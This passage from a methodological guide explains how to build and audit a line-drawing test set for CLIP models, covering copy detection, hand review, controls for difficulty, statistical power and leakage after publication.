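The claim therefore has to be modest: "At most 0.4% of LAION-Natural consists of line drawings, judging by hand labels on a random sample of 3,000 images." This names the corpus, the measure and the way the test set differs from the corpus (style), and makes clear that the style is rare in the corpus, not absent. A model could learn a lot from 230,000 drawings, so a team that can afford to train its own model should first use a classifier and a caption search to find and delete as many of them as it can.

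### Collecting the drawings

The team wants only the style to be unfamiliar, so it picks animals that each appear in at least 1,000 pairs in LAION-Natural. It asks 100 illustrators for one drawing of every animal, plus some spares. A written rule defines a line drawing as dark lines on a plain background, with no colour, no shading that imitates fur and no text.

The illustrators may send old work, so some of the drawings are already online. For each one, the team records who drew it, when, and whether it has appeared on a website or in a book. It also asks whether the illustrator traced a photograph, because the photograph could be in the training data.

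### Estimating how many copies the search misses

The team runs a copy detector over LAION-Natural, checks the matches by eye, and confirms that 47 drawings have copies there. The team replaces those drawings with spares, which go through the same search.

To estimate how many copies the detector missed, the team plants some. It takes 500 line drawings that it knows are in LAION-Natural, edits each one, and searches for the original. The detector finds 470, so its recall is r = 470/500 = 94%, give or take about 2 points. If it finds real copies equally well, the number it missed is

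missed = found × (1 − r) / r = 47 × 0.06 / 0.94 = 3

*Dataset and Case Studies for Visual Near-Duplicates Detection* (2022) describes a test of this kind on a collection of 64,957 images. The test's 221 queries all came from 10 source images, so a few unusually easy or hard images could have skewed the result. Using 500 different drawings avoids this problem.

The planted edits have to resemble the changes that real copies undergo. LAION-Natural's makers filtered out most flat, clean drawings, so a drawing is more likely to survive there as a photograph of a book page or a sketchbook, with paper texture and shadows. The detector is worst at finding exactly these copies:

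| Edit | Planted | Found | Recall | Real copies found | Estimated real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resized and recompressed | 200 | 199 | 99.5% | 10 | 10.1 |
| Cropped | 150 | 144 | 96% | 12 | 12.5 |
| Mirrored or rotated | 100 | 92 | 92% | 4 | 4.3 |
| Photographed on paper | 50 | 35 | 70% | 21 | 30.0 |
| All | 500 | 470 | 94% | 47 | 56.9 |

Dividing the number of real copies found of each kind by the recall for that kind, then adding the results, gives a total of about 57. The detector therefore missed about 10 copies, rather than the 3 implied by its overall recall of 94%. That figure was too optimistic because 40% of the planted copies had only been resized and recompressed. The corrected estimate still leaves out copies edited in ways the team didn't think of.

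### Reviewing a sample by hand

As a second check, the team reviews 300 random drawings from those that passed the search. Reviewers compare each drawing by eye with the 50 closest of the 57 million images, as ranked by a different encoder. If they used the copy detector's ranking, they would probably miss the same copies it missed.

The reviewers find no copies. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for such cases. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, where n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is 3/n. The rule works because, if a share p of the drawings had copies, the chance of finding none among 300 would be about e^(−300p), which falls to 5% when p is about 3/300, or 1%.

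The upper limit is therefore 3/300 = 1%, so up to 40 of the 4,000 drawings could still have copies. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require reviewing 3,000 drawings. If the reviewers had found one copy, the limit would have been about 1.6%.

The result fits the estimate from the planted copies. If 10 of the 4,000 drawings have copies, a random sample of 300 has a 46% chance of including none of them. Even if 40 drawings had copies and the model were 20 points more accurate on those drawings, the score would rise by only 0.2 points.

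### Separating distance from difficulty

Suppose the model gets 50% of the drawings right. That could be because it has rarely seen line drawings, or because the drawings are hard to recognise. The team uses four controls to tell these explanations apart.

Before testing any model, the team checks the labels by showing each drawing to three people who haven't been told what it depicts. If fewer than two of them name the right animal, the team replaces the drawing. *LAION-C* similarly removed images that showed objects from a second class or required specific cultural knowledge.

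**A human baseline.** As in LAION-C's experiment, a new group of people chooses from the same list of names as the model. They get 93% of the drawings right, so the drawings contain enough information to identify nearly all the animals. This doesn't mean a model trained on photographs should do equally well, because people have been looking at drawings since childhood.

**Matched photographs.** The team collects 4,000 photographs of the same 40 animals in similar poses and searches the training data for copies of these too, since copies could raise the model's score on photographs and exaggerate its loss on drawings. The model gets 80% of the photographs right, 30 points more than on the drawings. When the team cuts the animals out of the photographs and puts them on white backgrounds, accuracy falls to 74%, so about 6 of the 30 points come from the missing scenery.

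The last control is a second CLIP model that has learned the style. Its training set is the same size as the first model's but includes drawings.

| Training data | Photographs | Drawings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| LAION-Natural with drawings swapped in | 79% | 68% | 11 points |

The difference between the two losses is

(80 − 50) − (79 − 68) = 19 points

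The second model loses 11 points even though it has learned from drawings, so those 11 points reflect how hard the drawings are for this kind of model. The other 19 points of loss disappear when the training data includes the style. Comparing losses instead of raw scores also accounts for one model being slightly better overall.

This reasoning assumes that the training sets differ only in style. If the added drawings include many of the 40 animals, the second model has also learned those combinations of animal and style. Its training data needs a separate search for copies of the test drawings, because a corpus with millions of drawings is much more likely to contain them. The subtraction is also less reliable when a score is near 0% or 100%, because the score can't go much lower or higher.

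For the real models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained with and without 13 million renditions, the same calculation gives 23.7 points. Their photographs and renditions weren't matched, but both models took the same tests, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. They also released their trained models, so the team may not need to train its own.

### Moving the similarity threshold

The team has removed copies but not drawings that resemble a training image. To remove those too, it could set a limit on nearest-neighbour similarity and drop every drawing above it. The table shows how this would change the results.

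| Highest similarity allowed | Drawings left | Trained on LAION-Natural | Trained with drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4,000 | 50.0% | 68.0% |
| 0.80 | 3,800 | 49.2% | 67.5% |
| 0.70 | 3,000 | 46.5% | 66.0% |
| 0.60 | 1,600 | 42.0% | 63.0% |

With the strictest limit, accuracy falls by 8 points for the first model and 5 points for the second. The remaining drawings are probably stranger and harder to recognise, which would explain 5 points of the first model's drop. Only the other 3 points suggest that the first model had benefited from similar images in LAION-Natural.

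A team that picks the limit after seeing these scores can make its model look more or less robust. It should choose the limit beforehand, using known cases to calibrate the similarity scale, and publish the results for the other limits too.

### Dropping images that a model finds easy

Dropping drawings that one model already recognises would make the test harder, but it would also bias the test against that model. Suppose models A and B each recognise 600 of 1,000 drawings, including 450 that both recognise. Each recognises 150 that the other misses, and neither recognises the remaining 250. If the team keeps only the 400 drawings that A missed, A scores 0% and B scores 37.5%, although they are equally accurate on the full set.

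Low scores on a test built this way are weak evidence of how far it is from the training data. For example, Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions for language models. According to the University of Sydney (2026), it excluded every question that a leading AI model answered correctly, and GPT-4o scored 2.7% at its release in early 2025.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied this kind of filtering on four language tests, using 18 models as filters. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The ranking of the models depended on which model was used as the filter, and models built from the same base as the filter did especially badly. The filtered sets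 also contained a disproportionate number of examples whose labels people disagreed about.

The team should therefore drop drawings only for reasons that don't depend on a model's answers, such as a copy in the training data, a disputed label or a breach of the style rule. A similarity limit can reintroduce the bias if the encoder that measures similarity is closely related to the model under test. Makers of a test set that was filtered with models can at least check for bias. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compares 15 models from the families used in its filtering with three from other families, question by question.

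### Is a 3-point difference detectable?

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent images is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For 50% accuracy on 4,000 drawings, the standard error is 0.79 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.5 points either side. If two models each have this standard error and the team treats their scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.1 points.

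But both models label the same drawings, and they tend to find the same ones hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models drawing by drawing, which gives

SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B )

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual images. With ρ = 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.79 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, that difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. That is 2.2 points for the paired comparison, so a 3-point difference looks easily detectable.

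This assumes that the drawings are independent, but each illustrator made 40 of them. If one illustrator's odd style suits model A better than model B, it may affect all 40. Suppose the difference between the models' scores has a correlation of 0.05 between drawings by the same illustrator. With m drawings per illustrator, this multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × 0.05, or 2.95 for m = 40.

| How the team compares models on 4,000 drawings | Standard error | Smallest difference it can reliably detect |
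|---|---|---|
| As separate samples, all drawings independent | 1.1 points | 3.1 points |
| Paired, all drawings independent | 0.8 points | 2.2 points |
| Paired, 100 illustrators with 40 drawings each | 1.4 points | 3.8 points |
| Paired, 400 illustrators with 10 drawings each | 1.0 points | 2.7 points |

With 100 illustrators, the team would miss a 3-point difference about 40% of the time. Recruiting 400 illustrators for the same total number of drawings would solve this. Effects of this size are realistic, even with a correlation as small as 0.05. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled after allowing for related questions.

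LAION-C uses 273 images per class so that a 3% difference between models would be statistically significant. In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The example uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference in scores, but its stated assumptions imply 1/12, which would give 727 questions. A CLIP model's answer is either right or wrong, so the scores vary more, and by the same formula the team would need about 2,200 independent drawings.

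Comparing many models can also produce false positives. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would show a significant difference at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that corrects for this and handles paired comparisons, related items and sample sizes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that a single error bar per model is generally not enough to compare every pair on a leaderboard, so the team should publish each model's answer to every drawing.

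### What happens after publication

Once the drawings are online, crawlers can collect them from the download page, copies that other researchers post, and figures in papers. Copies posted next to the animal's name do the most harm. Releasing the drawings in a single archive with meaningless file names would make this less likely, but the team can't control how others repost them.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows how far this has gone with language models. It reports a test of four recent models on 20 benchmarks, in which the models kept writing after answering a question. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming test HumanEval word for word, with their solutions, although these weren't in its input. Marking all the reproduced examples wrong cut its average score from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last. This adjustment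 is deliberately harsh, since the model might have solved some of those problems anyway. CLIP models don't write text, so finding leaked drawings requires a search of the training data or a comparison with drawings that never went online.

The team can make that comparison possible by holding some drawings back. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal knowledge, has a public part, a private part for the leaderboard, and a reserve to replace the private part if that part leaks. The team could publish 2,000 drawings, keep 1,200 private and hold 800 in reserve. It should keep each illustrator's drawings in the same part, so that nobody can train on public drawings by the illustrators in the private part.

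To keep the drawings private, the team has to control who receives them. *M-GATE* (2026) points out that testing a model through its provider means sending the provider the questions, and asks for terms that forbid training on them. Many CLIP models can be downloaded, so the team can test those on its own computers.

A model may score higher on the public part of a test because it has seen that part or because that part is easier. NitiBench+ treats a public score far above the private one as proof that the model has seen the public part. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, most models scored higher on the public half, by up to 9.6 points, but the paper treats the gap as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of contamination. The team should measure the gap on models trained before the release, then look for later models with a larger one. With 2,000 public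 and 1,200 private drawings, chance alone can produce a gap of 3.6 points, and more if drawings by the same illustrator get similar scores.

Holding drawings back keeps a model from training on copies of them, but not from training on other line drawings, which are common in web data. The original claim remains valid because LAION-Natural is a fixed set of files, but it doesn't cover models trained on another corpus. Each new corpus needs its own audit for both copies and style. The team should give every version of the test set a number and a date, never change a version after release, and list the corpora each version has been checked against.

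### What to disclose

A report on the test set should include:

- the claim, with its corpus, respect and measure, and the share of the corpus that the team could search
- where the drawings came from, when the illustrators made them, and the written rule for style
- the copy detector and its threshold, its recall for each kind of planted edit, and the number of copies removed
- the number of drawings reviewed by hand, and the upper limit on the share with copies
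- every reason for dropping a drawing, how many the team dropped for each, and whether any model's answers played a part
- results at several similarity limits, with the encoder used
- scores for people, for matched photographs and, if possible, for a model that has learned the style
- standard errors that allow for drawings by the same illustrator, and each model's answer to every public drawing
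- the version and date, which drawings are public, and the date and result of the latest audit for each corpus
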